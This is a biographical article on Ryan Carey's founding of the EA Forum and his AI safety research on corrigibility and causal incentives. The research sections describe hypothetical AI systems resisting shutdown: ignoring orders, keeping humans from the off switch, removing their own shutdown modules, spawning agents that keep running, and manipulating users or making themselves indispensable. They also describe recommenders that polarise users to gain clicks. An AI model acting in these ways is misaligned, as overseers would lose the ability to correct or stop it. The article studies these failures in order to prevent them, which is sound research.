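# Ryan Carey's career: founding the EA Forum, AI safety research and the study of causal incentives

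## From medicine to founding the Effective Altruism Forum

Ryan Carey is a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He trained as a doctor in Melbourne, and in 2014 he founded the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people who want to work out how to do the most good. It is one of the main places where effective altruists argue about which problems matter most, including AI safety. Carey then left medicine for research, first at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and later at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research centre that has since closed. With Tom Everitt of DeepMind and others, he developed graphical methods for working out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, and formal definitions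 of human control over such a system. By July 2026 he was a research manager at MATS, a programme in which experienced mentors train new AI safety researchers.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. In their introduction to *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015), which Carey edited, the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill describe an effective altruist as someone who is open to every way of doing good, uses evidence to find the one with the biggest effect, acts on it, and makes altruism a significant part of life. Much of the moral force comes from an old example of Singer's. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it means muddying their clothes, and that distance makes no moral difference. So people who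 could save a distant stranger with as little sacrifice ought to do it. Many effective altruists give away a tenth or more of their income, often to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, and others choose their careers by how much good they can do.

Some of them came to think that the most important cause is existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Their argument is based on expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that the future could hold a trillion people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million future lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could hope to save. The argument assumes that people who do not yet exist count as much as those alive now, and that anyone can estimate such tiny changes in probability. Many people reject these assumptions. In 2015,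 Singer and MacAskill wrote only that reducing existential risk might be the most important cause. Advanced AI is one of these risks, and Carey eventually chose to work on it.

### Medicine and Felicifia

Carey studied medicine at Monash University in Melbourne from 2008 to 2012. During his first year there, he and another user, Sasha Cooper, relaunched Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. According to *Timeline of Felicifia*, Seth Baum started Felicifia as a personal blog in September 2006 and named it after the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's method for adding up pleasures and pains. A first forum followed, but by August 2008 Baum was saying that activity had died down. Cooper compared software packages in September, and the new forum opened around October. In *Some Early History of Effective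 Altruism*, Anthis (2022) credits Carey and Cooper with turning Baum's blog into a public forum, but doesn't mention the first forum. Carey also proposed a Felicifia wiki in December 2010 and announced its launch the following April.

Felicifia was small, but a good number of its users later became important in effective altruism. Anthis, one of them, lists MacAskill, Toby Ord, Carl Shulman, Brian Tomasik and Sam Bankman-Fried among the others. Some of the movement's ideas appeared there early. In January 2010 Anthis asked which careers a utilitarian should consider, and users who replied sorted them into earning money to give away, working directly on a problem, and building a movement, a division that effective altruists still use. In a comment on *When Did EA Start?*, Erich Grunewald pointed to a 2009 thread in which a user proposed judging causes by "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity".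 Four years later, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote about importance, tractability and neglectedness, which are much the same criteria.

In *Comments on Jacy Reese Anthis' "Some early history of EA"* (July 2022), Carey objected that Anthis's history could leave readers thinking Felicifia had mattered about as much as the Oxford community around MacAskill and Ord. He ranked it third or fourth among the groups that produced the movement. It had given some loose social support to people who lived far from any organisation, and some interesting ideas and people emerged from it, but most of the work happened elsewhere. He also guessed that MacAskill and Ord had done perhaps 20% of the work of founding effective altruism, and that something like it would probably have appeared without them. Anthis agreed that Oxford had played the larger part but put the two founders' share well below 20%. Carey's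 low estimate of Felicifia's importance carries some weight because, having relaunched the site, he had reason to inflate it.

### Building the Forum

By 2014 effective altruists held much of their discussion in a Facebook group and on personal blogs. They also had a group blog, but it had gone quiet. According to the Forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, the blog ran from 2012 to 2014 and carried posts by early members of the community. Carey thought the scattering of discussion did real damage, because newcomers could hardly get up to speed on a question and writers had little reason to produce anything lasting when a good Facebook comment was buried within days.

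His solution was to reuse the software behind LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and, often, AI, which had threaded comments, a searchable archive and voting. The developers Trike Apps built the new site from LessWrong's code in about a month, using a design by Mihai Badic. Carey set out the plan on LessWrong in *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, and the site opened on 10 September 2014. It had no wiki and, at least at first, no institutional affiliation. Carey expected the new forum to take practical questions about doing good, while the technical side of AI, decision theory and anthropics (the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence) would stay on LessWrong.

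To give the forum enough content to attract users, Carey carried over about a hundred articles from the old blog, asked people to write pieces for the launch, and planned to curate content himself for the first month. A sidebar showed recent posts from GiveWell, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and individual bloggers. Anyone could comment and vote immediately, but posting an article required 30 points of karma, a score based on other users' votes. After the first month, Carey lowered the requirement to ten.

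The forum was designed to sort contributions mainly by karma. Readers voted useful contributions up, the software hid those that enough readers had voted down, and the sidebar displayed each month's top users. In *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*, Carey acknowledged that people tend to vote for comments they agree with, even poorly argued ones, and that this can lead to groupthink. The user Robby Bensinger had raised this problem, and at his suggestion the buttons read "I found this helpful" and "I didn't find this helpful" instead of referring to liking. The wording could only encourage readers to vote differently, since the software didn't stop them from marking every opinion they agreed with as helpful.

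Carey counted 36 new posts in the forum's first three weeks and 43 by the end of the first month. The old blog's average was given as 0.1 posts a week, but that can only describe its dormant spell, because a hundred articles over two years comes to about one a week. Even so, the first month was a tenfold increase on that higher rate, though any site is likely to look busier than usual in its launch month, and Carey was still recruiting much of the writing himself. Felicifia closed to new users that October.

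Supportive commenters on the LessWrong announcement raised several worries. One doubted that the Forum would reach critical mass without a group of people who could regularly write well, and asked whether Carey had approached the existing bloggers about cross-posting. Carey agreed that contributors were crucial. He replied that he was seeking the bloggers' goodwill for the moment, and would recruit regular writers and organisers of local meetups once the site had enough content to make the invitation attractive.

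Another commenter worried that the site would draw too narrow an audience. If four-fifths of its users came from LessWrong, the commenter argued, it would mostly repeat conversations already happening there, whereas people working full-time in public health or poverty relief would contribute and benefit more. The commenter expected the amount of mathematics on the front page to scare such people off.

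Participants in the thread disagreed about moderation. One wanted the moderators to heed "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism", an essay by LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on how online communities decay when nobody is willing to throw people out, and to shut down divisive arguments about race and gender. A second replied that the essay relied on personal experience, cited no studies, and gave advice suited to an older internet, where moderators could only delete a message or leave it up. This participant argued that a forum could let people write freely if votes brought good posts to the top. The Forum's early experience favoured the second view. Carey had no moderation tools until the end of the first month, and by then he had not needed to delete any comments. Some years later, a moderator estimated that the work took less than an hour a week.

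### The Handbook and the handover

While running the Forum and studying for a master's degree in London, Carey edited the *Handbook*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, published in 2015. It collects 24 short pieces, many of them reprinted blog posts, on what effective altruism is, how to judge charities, how to choose a career and which cause to pick, and ends with seven organisations' descriptions of themselves. The space given to each topic shows how the movement presented itself at the time. GiveWell's account of its recommended charities fills about 25 of some 135 pages, while the essay on preventing human extinction, by Nick Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage, fills seven. AI is covered mainly in a brief chapter on MIRI by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director.

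Volunteers ran the Forum for its first few years. Carey managed and moderated it, Rebecca Raible and Alison Woodman later took on much of the moderating, Trike Apps hosted it for free, and people from the charity Rethink Charity (formerly .impact) maintained the code. Some time before November 2018, the volunteers passed the main responsibility for it to CEA, as CEA announced in *Changes to the EA Forum*. Carey explained in a comment there that he had moved towards research and CEA had grown, so it no longer made sense for him to spend time managing a website. He offered to keep advising.

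The handover ended the Forum's institutional independence. One user objected to CEA's plan to move the site to a subdomain of its introductory website. That website was meant to welcome newcomers, whereas the Forum was dense, argumentative and sometimes unfriendly, and the user thought the association would harm both. CEA replied that the address would change little, because the Forum already came fourth in a Google search for "effective altruism", and that people can tell the start-up investor Y Combinator apart from Hacker News, the rowdy discussion site it runs. Another user asked whether CEA would now remove posts it considered unhelpful to the movement. CEA said it would keep the existing rules against spam, abuse and advocacy of serious harm, and that it did not expect readers to take every post as CEA's own view.

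CEA relaunched the site on 8 November 2018. In *Welcome to the New Forum!*, Gertler (2018) said that the original was meant to support intellectual progress and help the community coordinate, and that the new version would take both further. The new version had a dedicated team and, like the original, ran on code from LessWrong. CEA began moving the Forum off that code only in 2026, shifting it page by page to a new codebase (*EA Forum update*).

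### Carey's later view of the Forum

In 2025, with participation falling and CEA weighing how much to keep spending on the Forum, Carey argued in a comment for keeping it alive for another five to ten years. For two decades, he wrote, there had always been one or two places online where isolated utilitarians and effective altruists could find each other, get feedback on their ideas and go on to become researchers. Felicifia had been the first, and the Forum was its successor. He thought local groups could not replace it, because they did not reach everywhere and rarely went as deep. He considered this role much more important than growing the movement. He did not think LessWrong or Reddit could fill it, and he thought discussion across Substack and Twitter might not last more than a few years. In his view, the Forum could keep filling this role without much new technology. He also doubted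 that it would decline if CEA stopped looking after its content, since people might keep posting research there.

He also questioned whether the Forum was to blame for its own decline. Applications to CEA's events had also fallen sharply, which suggested to him that the community was shrinking or losing enthusiasm. CEA still focused mainly on growth in 2025, and cut staff time on the Forum from about five full-time positions to about two. Sarah Cheng, who led the team, came to hold priorities close to Carey's. When she left CEA in 2026, she wrote that a smaller, healthier Forum would be better than a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet.

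On 28 July 2026, CEA changed the Forum's front page to show posts that its staff had picked because they could change how people use their money or careers (Tremlett, 2026, *The Featured Page*). Toby Tremlett, who made the picks, expected to add about six a week. Nearly all posts that passed 100 karma would also be added automatically, apart from announcements, community discussion and similar posts. CEA made the change partly because Tremlett expected a lot of mediocre AI-generated text and wanted to keep busy decision-makers reading. The old list of recent posts moved to a separate tab, which logged-in users could set as their default.

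Carey called the new layout "unserious". He could no longer see the latest posts among the featured items, comments and "quick takes" (short, informal posts), and he compared the page with screenshots of LessWrong and Hacker News to show what he missed. Replying to Tremlett, he said that his own reading experience was beside the point. He argued that readers should have direct access to a dense list of what people were writing about, and that writers should know a post would reach readers if other users voted it up. He thought that an editorial filter, with pictures where the vote counts used to be, made the site less intellectually serious and weakened the sense that it belonged to its users. He wanted the list back on the front page, even in third place, and did not ask CEA to remove the featured posts.

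CEA staff had answers to parts of this. In *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, Cheng had earlier defended the quick takes and popular comments as a success that had started new discussions, and noted that LessWrong had since copied both. After other readers complained about the pictures and wasted space, Tremlett had a plain list view of the featured posts running within two days, and called the whole page an experiment that CEA might undo in a few weeks. Readers who dislike the page can therefore avoid it, but the writer's side of Carey's complaint is harder to address because the automatic route onto the page depends on votes. As the user Nick Laing pointed out to Tremlett, 100 karma may be harder to reach for a post that the front page does not show by default.

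## Retraining as an AI safety researcher at MIRI and after

Carey set up the Forum while he was changing profession. He described the change in a 2019 essay that he and McCaslin wrote for effective altruists whose careers had stalled. His first professional experience in the movement was an internship at 80,000 Hours, where by his own account his work was "far from extraordinary". He heard there that he would probably be more useful as a funder than as a researcher. Carey still thought research gave him his best chance of a large impact in the long run, but thought he needed better maths and programming. He took a master's degree in bioinformatics at Imperial College London in 2014–2015, intending to work on genomics or brain emulation (simulating a brain on a computer). When he graduated, he still had too little research experience to lead a project on either subject, so he asked MIRI whether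 it could use a research assistant.

### The SHOW essay

The essay draws advice from this history and summarises it with the acronym SHOW. People whose applications keep failing can get skilled, through a degree or job outside effective altruism; get humble, by assisting someone more senior; get outside, by working in areas that effective altruists neglect, such as security and defence; or get weird, by working on a problem that hardly anyone else is. Carey and McCaslin considered the weird route the riskiest, since most projects chosen at random from a list of neglected ideas would be worth nothing.

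Carey argued most strongly for assisting a senior researcher. He thought people underestimate how much of a field's progress comes from its best researchers, and therefore how much good they could do by making one of them more productive. He also thought pride put people off, especially when the senior person was young. At MIRI he worked under Jessica Taylor, who was about his age, had equivalent credentials and had never managed anyone. He still improved much faster there than he had in a machine learning lab, and faster in the lab than in classes or studying alone. He wrote that organisations like MIRI and FHI received hundreds of applications a year for research posts, and perhaps a thirtieth as many requests to assist.

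When asked where that ratio came from, Carey called it an order-of-magnitude estimate. He had offered to assist various top researchers and was generally the only person asking at the time. He accepted that the gap was partly due to organisations advertising fewer assistant jobs. The essay also concedes that few senior people have time to manage an assistant and some could not pay one. A shortage of applicants is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of assistants, though it does suggest that there is little to lose by asking.

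### Learning to avoid catastrophes

In August 2016 MIRI announced that it would split its time between its older theoretical research and a new agenda on machine learning, which Taylor led. Carey joined her team the next month as an assistant research fellow. One of his first tasks was to write up one of Taylor's ideas for training systems to avoid rare disasters, which he posted as *Online Learning 2* (2016).

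A system encounters very few catastrophes in ordinary training. If a policy causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, a learner that draws inputs at random will need millions of them to discover the problem. Taylor proposed drawing test inputs from a guess about where the policy is likely to fail. If the guess contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives every dangerous input at least some known fraction of its proper weight, then the number of tests needed depends on the quality of the guess, not on how rare catastrophes are. The learner can make its mistakes in simulation before anyone deploys it. Carey acknowledged that a good enough guess might be very hard to find, and that the method would fail if the system could escape the simulation. A third post began to relax two of the simplifying assumptions, that inputs come from a fixed distribution and that training is fully separate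 from use.

The project wound down after about a year, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* reported that Taylor had left. Carey's main result from this period was his own paper about shutdown.

### Why an uncertain system would obey

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers and does not manipulate them. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent shutdown, since it would pursue that goal less well once switched off.

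Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) offers a way round this. In CIRL, a human and an AI system play a game in which both try to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what that is, so the system has to learn it from what the human does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) applied this to shutdown. Its robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The paper proved that the robot does best to wait if it is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational.

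In a made-up example, an action is worth either +10 or −20 to the human, with equal probability, and shutdown is worth 0. Acting at once is worth −5 on average. If the system waits, an informed human will allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The system obeys the shutdown command because the command shows that the action is worth −20.

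If the designers wrongly leave out the −20 case, the system assigns a probability of 1 to the action being worth 10. When the human orders a shutdown, none of the system's hypotheses can justify the order, so it treats the order as human error and acts anyway. The action's true average value is still −5. Further orders will not help, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The system may even try to keep the human away from the switch. If it assigns a 1% chance to the human pressing the switch by mistake, it values waiting at 9.9 and bypassing the human at 10.

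### The four failures in Carey's paper

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this weakness with a series of small games. On each turn, the human recommends an action and the system decides whether to follow it. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, while a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The system has the correct reward function in nine cases out of ten, but in the other a programmer has made a sign error that causes the system to value the −50 outcome at +54. The system does not account for the possibility of such an error.

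A faulty system always takes the risky action, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of games, the system is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the human's average return over all games by 2.5. Even if every other game gave the human the maximum of 2, the human would lose 0.6 on average. Carey then asked whether a shutdown button could give the human any strategy with a positive expected return.

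Adding a shutdown button is not enough, because the faulty system ignores a human's order to shut down and carries on. This breaks the most basic condition for corrigibility, that a system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.

Designers could instead hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders and let it decide everything else. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky path anyway. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if another route leads to the same reward and avoids the button, the faulty system takes it, because it expects the human to sometimes press the button by mistake. It has an incentive to keep the human from pressing the button, which a corrigible system should not have.

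The designers might then reward the system for shutting down. In Carey's version the reward is 100, far more than the system could get otherwise. Faulty systems now shut down, but working ones do too, because they have an incentive to press their own shutdown button, and the human gets nothing from either.

Carey's last patch uses utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. On shutdown, the system receives whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing, so it should neither seek nor avoid the button. In the simple form that Carey tested, the system's behaviour depends on trivial differences. If it would lose 0.01 by bypassing the button, it lets the human shut it down and the average returns to 0.9. If it would gain 0.01, perhaps because it can use the button's hardware for something else, it bypasses the button. Bypassing the button could equally represent the system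 removing the parts of itself that carry out shutdown, so the game also violates the condition that a system should create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

Making the system exactly indifferent doesn't solve this, because its choice is then undefined. Designers could tell it to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would then defer wherever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey left the problem open.

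Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50, so the negative averages in these games show that a system can fail but don't measure how often real systems would. The games also show that the earlier theorems depend on the system's beliefs about human values being correct given the evidence. A shutdown button ought not to need that assumption, because people want one for when something has gone wrong, and the error may well be in those beliefs. Carey thought some error likely, since nobody can compute over all possible worlds and values, and designers will have to rely on approximations.

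He also examined a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the system follows orders for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts them, and defers permanently if the model does badly. This catches some errors but not others. Suppose the system cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. The human's choices all look the same to it, so its predictions appear perfect. After the trial it does the wrong thing indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

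### Carey's remedy

Carey proposed that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions. A shutdown button can work only if some part of the system works, but that part could be one small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify rigorously. The rest of the system would need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Both conditions would have to hold even if the designers had made large mistakes about rewards, prior beliefs or the available actions.

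The override is easier to achieve than the conditions on incentives. In Carey's games, a system can comply with a hard-coded override and still get around it. He did not construct a system that met the conditions on incentives, and wrote only that it seemed quite feasible to describe one within CIRL. He presented the paper in 2018 at a conference on AI, ethics and society, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which was founded by Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*.

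### Is strict corrigibility desirable?

Researchers continued to study CIRL despite this. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later post, found that the off-switch result also fails in systems without programming errors. If the game lasts a hundred rounds, for instance, a system told to shut down after proposing a bad action may prefer to stay on and propose a better one. It may also overrule a human who makes mistakes, or act without asking when asking is burdensome. But most of these systems failed mildly, pausing or waiting for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. The post suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

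One of its authors went further in the comments and doubted that strict corrigibility was attainable or even desirable. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. It would do better to ask only when it was really unsure, provided its uncertainty was well calibrated, meaning that it was as confident as its record justified. The author also pointed out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that the inventors of CIRL had never, to the author's knowledge, claimed that it solved corrigibility under the errors Carey introduced.

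Carey's objection applies to the proviso about calibration. The same author gave the example of a system that is certain its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the system may decide that the user is embarrassed about having plain tastes, and serve vanilla. Another commenter thought the post should have concentrated on this kind of error, and argued that a system can cope with an irrational human if it knows exactly how the human is irrational, but not if its model of the human is wrong. The author agreed that such errors could never be eliminated, and favoured systems that stay uncertain between several models of human behaviour.

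That would make the failures Carey describes rarer but not impossible, because the right model might be missing from the list. The mug example is an argument against a robot that always asks first, but Carey's module would only require the robot to stop when told to, so it could still wash up unsupervised. Calibrated uncertainty may well be enough to make a good assistant, but it can't be the last resort when the calibration itself has failed.

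Another objection to obedience is that a system that accepts every correction will also accept harmful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responded to a critic's complaint that safety researchers would be alarmed whether or not an AI resisted attempts to turn it evil. The post replied that researchers had been asking for almost a decade for AIs that do not resist. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the wrong people could still give the orders.

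Later papers have added further conditions to the off-switch result. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to a system already trying to serve a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that even a well-aligned system may resist shutdown when it has private information. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent that regards its goal as settled will treat human oversight as a hindrance, whatever the goal. Clark also argues that an uncertain agent will defer only if its uncertainty is calibrated and the humans are rational enough. Carey returned to the problem with Tom Everitt, and in 2023 they defined a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability.

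CIRL has meanwhile become more practical. Its games, now usually called assistance games, were long too hard to solve at scale. *The Oversight Game* credits Assistance Zero, a 2025 system, with the first scalable method for solving them. Assistance Zero's developers tested the method in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

### Short posts and a forecast, 2016–2018

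Carey held several short posts around this time. His CV lists a research internship at FHI in 2016–2017. He worked on using machine learning to predict judgements that people reach only after slow deliberation, and co-wrote a 2018 Oxford report on the subject with others including Owain Evans, who managed FHI's internship programme. As a contractor for the research organisation Ought, he studied how to combine answers from safe question-answering systems, according to the Foresight Institute. He was a research engineering intern at OpenAI in 2018, though his CV lists no project there.

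In July 2018 he published *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) on the website of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. OpenAI had just estimated that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, and had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Carey forecast how long anyone could afford this growth. Computation per experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that the largest so far, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. If costs kept rising at that rate, an experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper specialised hardware might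 add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

He also compared the trend with estimates of the computation in a human brain. On the median estimate, 3.5 more years of growth would be enough to simulate a brain for eighteen years of childhood. An AI that learned as efficiently as a human, with similar data and built-in knowledge, might then match an adult. Simulating the whole evolution of the brain would remain out of reach for decades. Carey thought general AI would probably need less computation than simulating evolution, but he did not commit to a date.

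AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* discussed a more pessimistic reading of the same trend. If progress had required such rapid growth in spending, AI might resemble drug development, where costs rise exponentially but results do not come faster. Anyone more optimistic needed a reason to treat AI differently, and the brain estimates in Carey's post might provide one.

The 3.5-month doubling did not last. By Carey's figures, the largest private experiments would have cost $20 billion by early 2022 or early 2023, but OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost more than $100 million. Spending kept rising, but more slowly, which delayed the brain milestones. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. Carey had called that a bold prediction, because private organisations would be unable to keep up before then.

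## Causal incentives and human control: the work at Oxford and with DeepMind

In November 2018, four months after his compute forecast, Carey returned to FHI as a research fellow. He stayed until July 2022 and led its AI safety team from 2019. He began a doctorate in 2020, so much of his work from these years was also doctoral research. He co-founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which his CV dates to 2021. The CV also lists an internship at DeepMind from July to October 2022.

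His early papers at FHI took up existing ideas in AI safety. In 2019 he studied quantilisation as a way to stop systems from gaming their objectives. A quantilising system picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. He and Vojtech Kovarik also studied when a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human, favours the truthful side. The research that occupied him for most of his time at Oxford began with conversations at FHI that year with Tom Everitt of DeepMind. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, recalled that they had discussed the computer scientist Judea Pearl's models of cause and effect, which seemed relevant to problems in AI safety.

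### How the definitions developed

Everitt's group at DeepMind published the first paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which defined two incentives. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if it could expect to do better by learning the variable's value before acting, and an intervention incentive if it could expect to do better by setting that value. Carey was not a co-author, but Everitt and his colleagues thanked him for his help.

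Carey and Eric Langlois jointly led the next paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), which pointed out that the earlier definitions of intervention and observation incentives overstate an agent's incentives, because they include things the agent cannot do. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so it has an intervention incentive on that resignation even if it has no way to bring it about. A pilot has an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even when the altitude sensors are beyond repair. Neither incentive can affect what the agent does. The paper replaced the earlier definitions with ones that count only what an agent can influence or respond to.

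Everitt, Carey and Langlois then jointly led *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which combined the two lines of work and superseded both earlier papers. Carey also helped write PyCID, a free software library for analysing the diagrams.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, the quantities it is trying to maximise (called utilities), and other features of the world. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable before it chooses. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a machine learning system would do if it pursued a given objective well. Everitt, Fox and colleagues later explained to a wider audience, in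 *Incentives from a causal perspective*, that this approach doesn't require understanding the system's internal workings.

The diagram shows only which variables affect which. To calculate anything, a modeller adds a function for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution over whatever the diagram leaves out. The agent supplies the function for the decision, its policy, which maps what it sees to what it does. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

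An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its utility by influencing X. The formal definition separates a decision's effect on X from its other effects. Let U be the utility the agent actually gets, and let U<sub>X(d)</sub> be the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, there is some d for which the expected value of U<sub>X(d)</sub> differs from that of U.

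*Agent Incentives* proved that anyone can check for this incentive by looking at the diagram. In a setting with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

If there is no such path, no choice of functions or probabilities can create the incentive, so a designer can rule it out without measuring anything. A path means that some functions and probabilities would create the incentive, though the real ones may not. The test can't show an incentive's strength or direction. For example, the path is the same whether an assistant does better by informing its user or by deceiving them.

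The result also depends on the diagram being right, since a missing arrow can hide an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that designers often know which arrows to draw because they decided what the agent would see and what it would be rewarded for.

The paper also defined response incentives. A variable has one if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in that variable. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but not to a person's race. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects their grades, so the most accurate predictor responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs. Gender has no effect on grades in the example, so using it would not make the predictions more accurate. The university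 could remove the incentive on race by withholding the applicant's school from the predictor, but the predictions would then be less accurate.

### The recommender example

The safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so a causal path runs from the decision through the opinions to the utility.

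Suppose that neutral posts get 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 later. Polarising posts get only 0.4 now, but they shift the user's opinions and get 0.8 later. A system that maximises total clicks will polarise the user, since this gets 1.2 clicks rather than 1.0. If the user's opinions had stayed as they would have been under neutral posts, polarising posts would have got 0.4 both times, or 0.8 in total. The formal definition depends on whether there is a difference like this one, between 1.2 and 0.8.

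The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Polarising posts would then score 0.8 and neutral ones 1.0, so the system would show neutral posts. It would still have an incentive to find posts that the user would like, but changing the user's opinions couldn't raise its score. The incentive to change opinions could return if the prediction model was trained on data from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. Everitt and colleagues suggested training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

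The new reward gives the system no incentive to change the user's opinions, but they may change anyway. If a divisive post would get 0.6 clicks based on the user's original opinions, the redesigned system would show it, and the user might still become polarised.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised the redesign and examined this weakness. They called part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They suggested political beliefs as an example. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. It calculates the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default action.

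An agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part, but the result is safe only if that part is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compared something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. They thought people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, but left proving stability as an open problem. They also noted that experiments generally cannot identify these effects more than one step ahead, so designers would need a causal model they already trusted.

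### What shutdown instructability requires

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used the diagrams to return to the shutdown problem that Carey had left open at MIRI.

The example in the new paper is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users benefit from the conversation and others don't. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or open a new window and carry on after being told to stop. In the general model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. The system then shuts down or keeps running, which affects the human's utility. Carey and Everitt treated the agent's response and the shutdown as separate events, because an agent may try to comply after creating other agents that keep running.

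They called an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact make the request.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever the information available to them implies that they would be worse off if the agent continued. The agent must act so that this is certain to hold. The human may also request shutdown unnecessarily.
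- Caution: shutdown itself must leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

Caution, the third condition, is needed because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose that switching the agent off is worth −10 to the human and leaving it on is worth −5. A vigilant human leaves it on and loses 5, so the agent never has to disobey. Caution rules out this agent because shutdown is worth −10.

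An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good, so on average the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Caution makes shutdown worth zero or more. The guarantee is modest, because an agent that shuts down immediately and never does anything useful also meets the conditions, as long as shutting it down is harmless.

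### Being right without being under control

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also studied agents that don't need it. An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would leave the human worse off, whether or not the human asks. If it is also cautious, it gives the same guarantee of non-negative expected utility. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is not true. For example, the chatbot could manipulate users into requesting the opposite of what would benefit them, and then do the opposite of what they request. It would stop whenever it should, but the user would have no control over it.

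That lack of control matters if the user's values change. Alex Turner had proposed a test called non-obstruction, which an AI system passes if people who wanted something different, and acted accordingly, would still do at least as well with it as with shutdown. The inverting chatbot fails this test because a user who simply wanted it to follow their instructions would get a utility of −1 from it, compared with 0 from shutdown.

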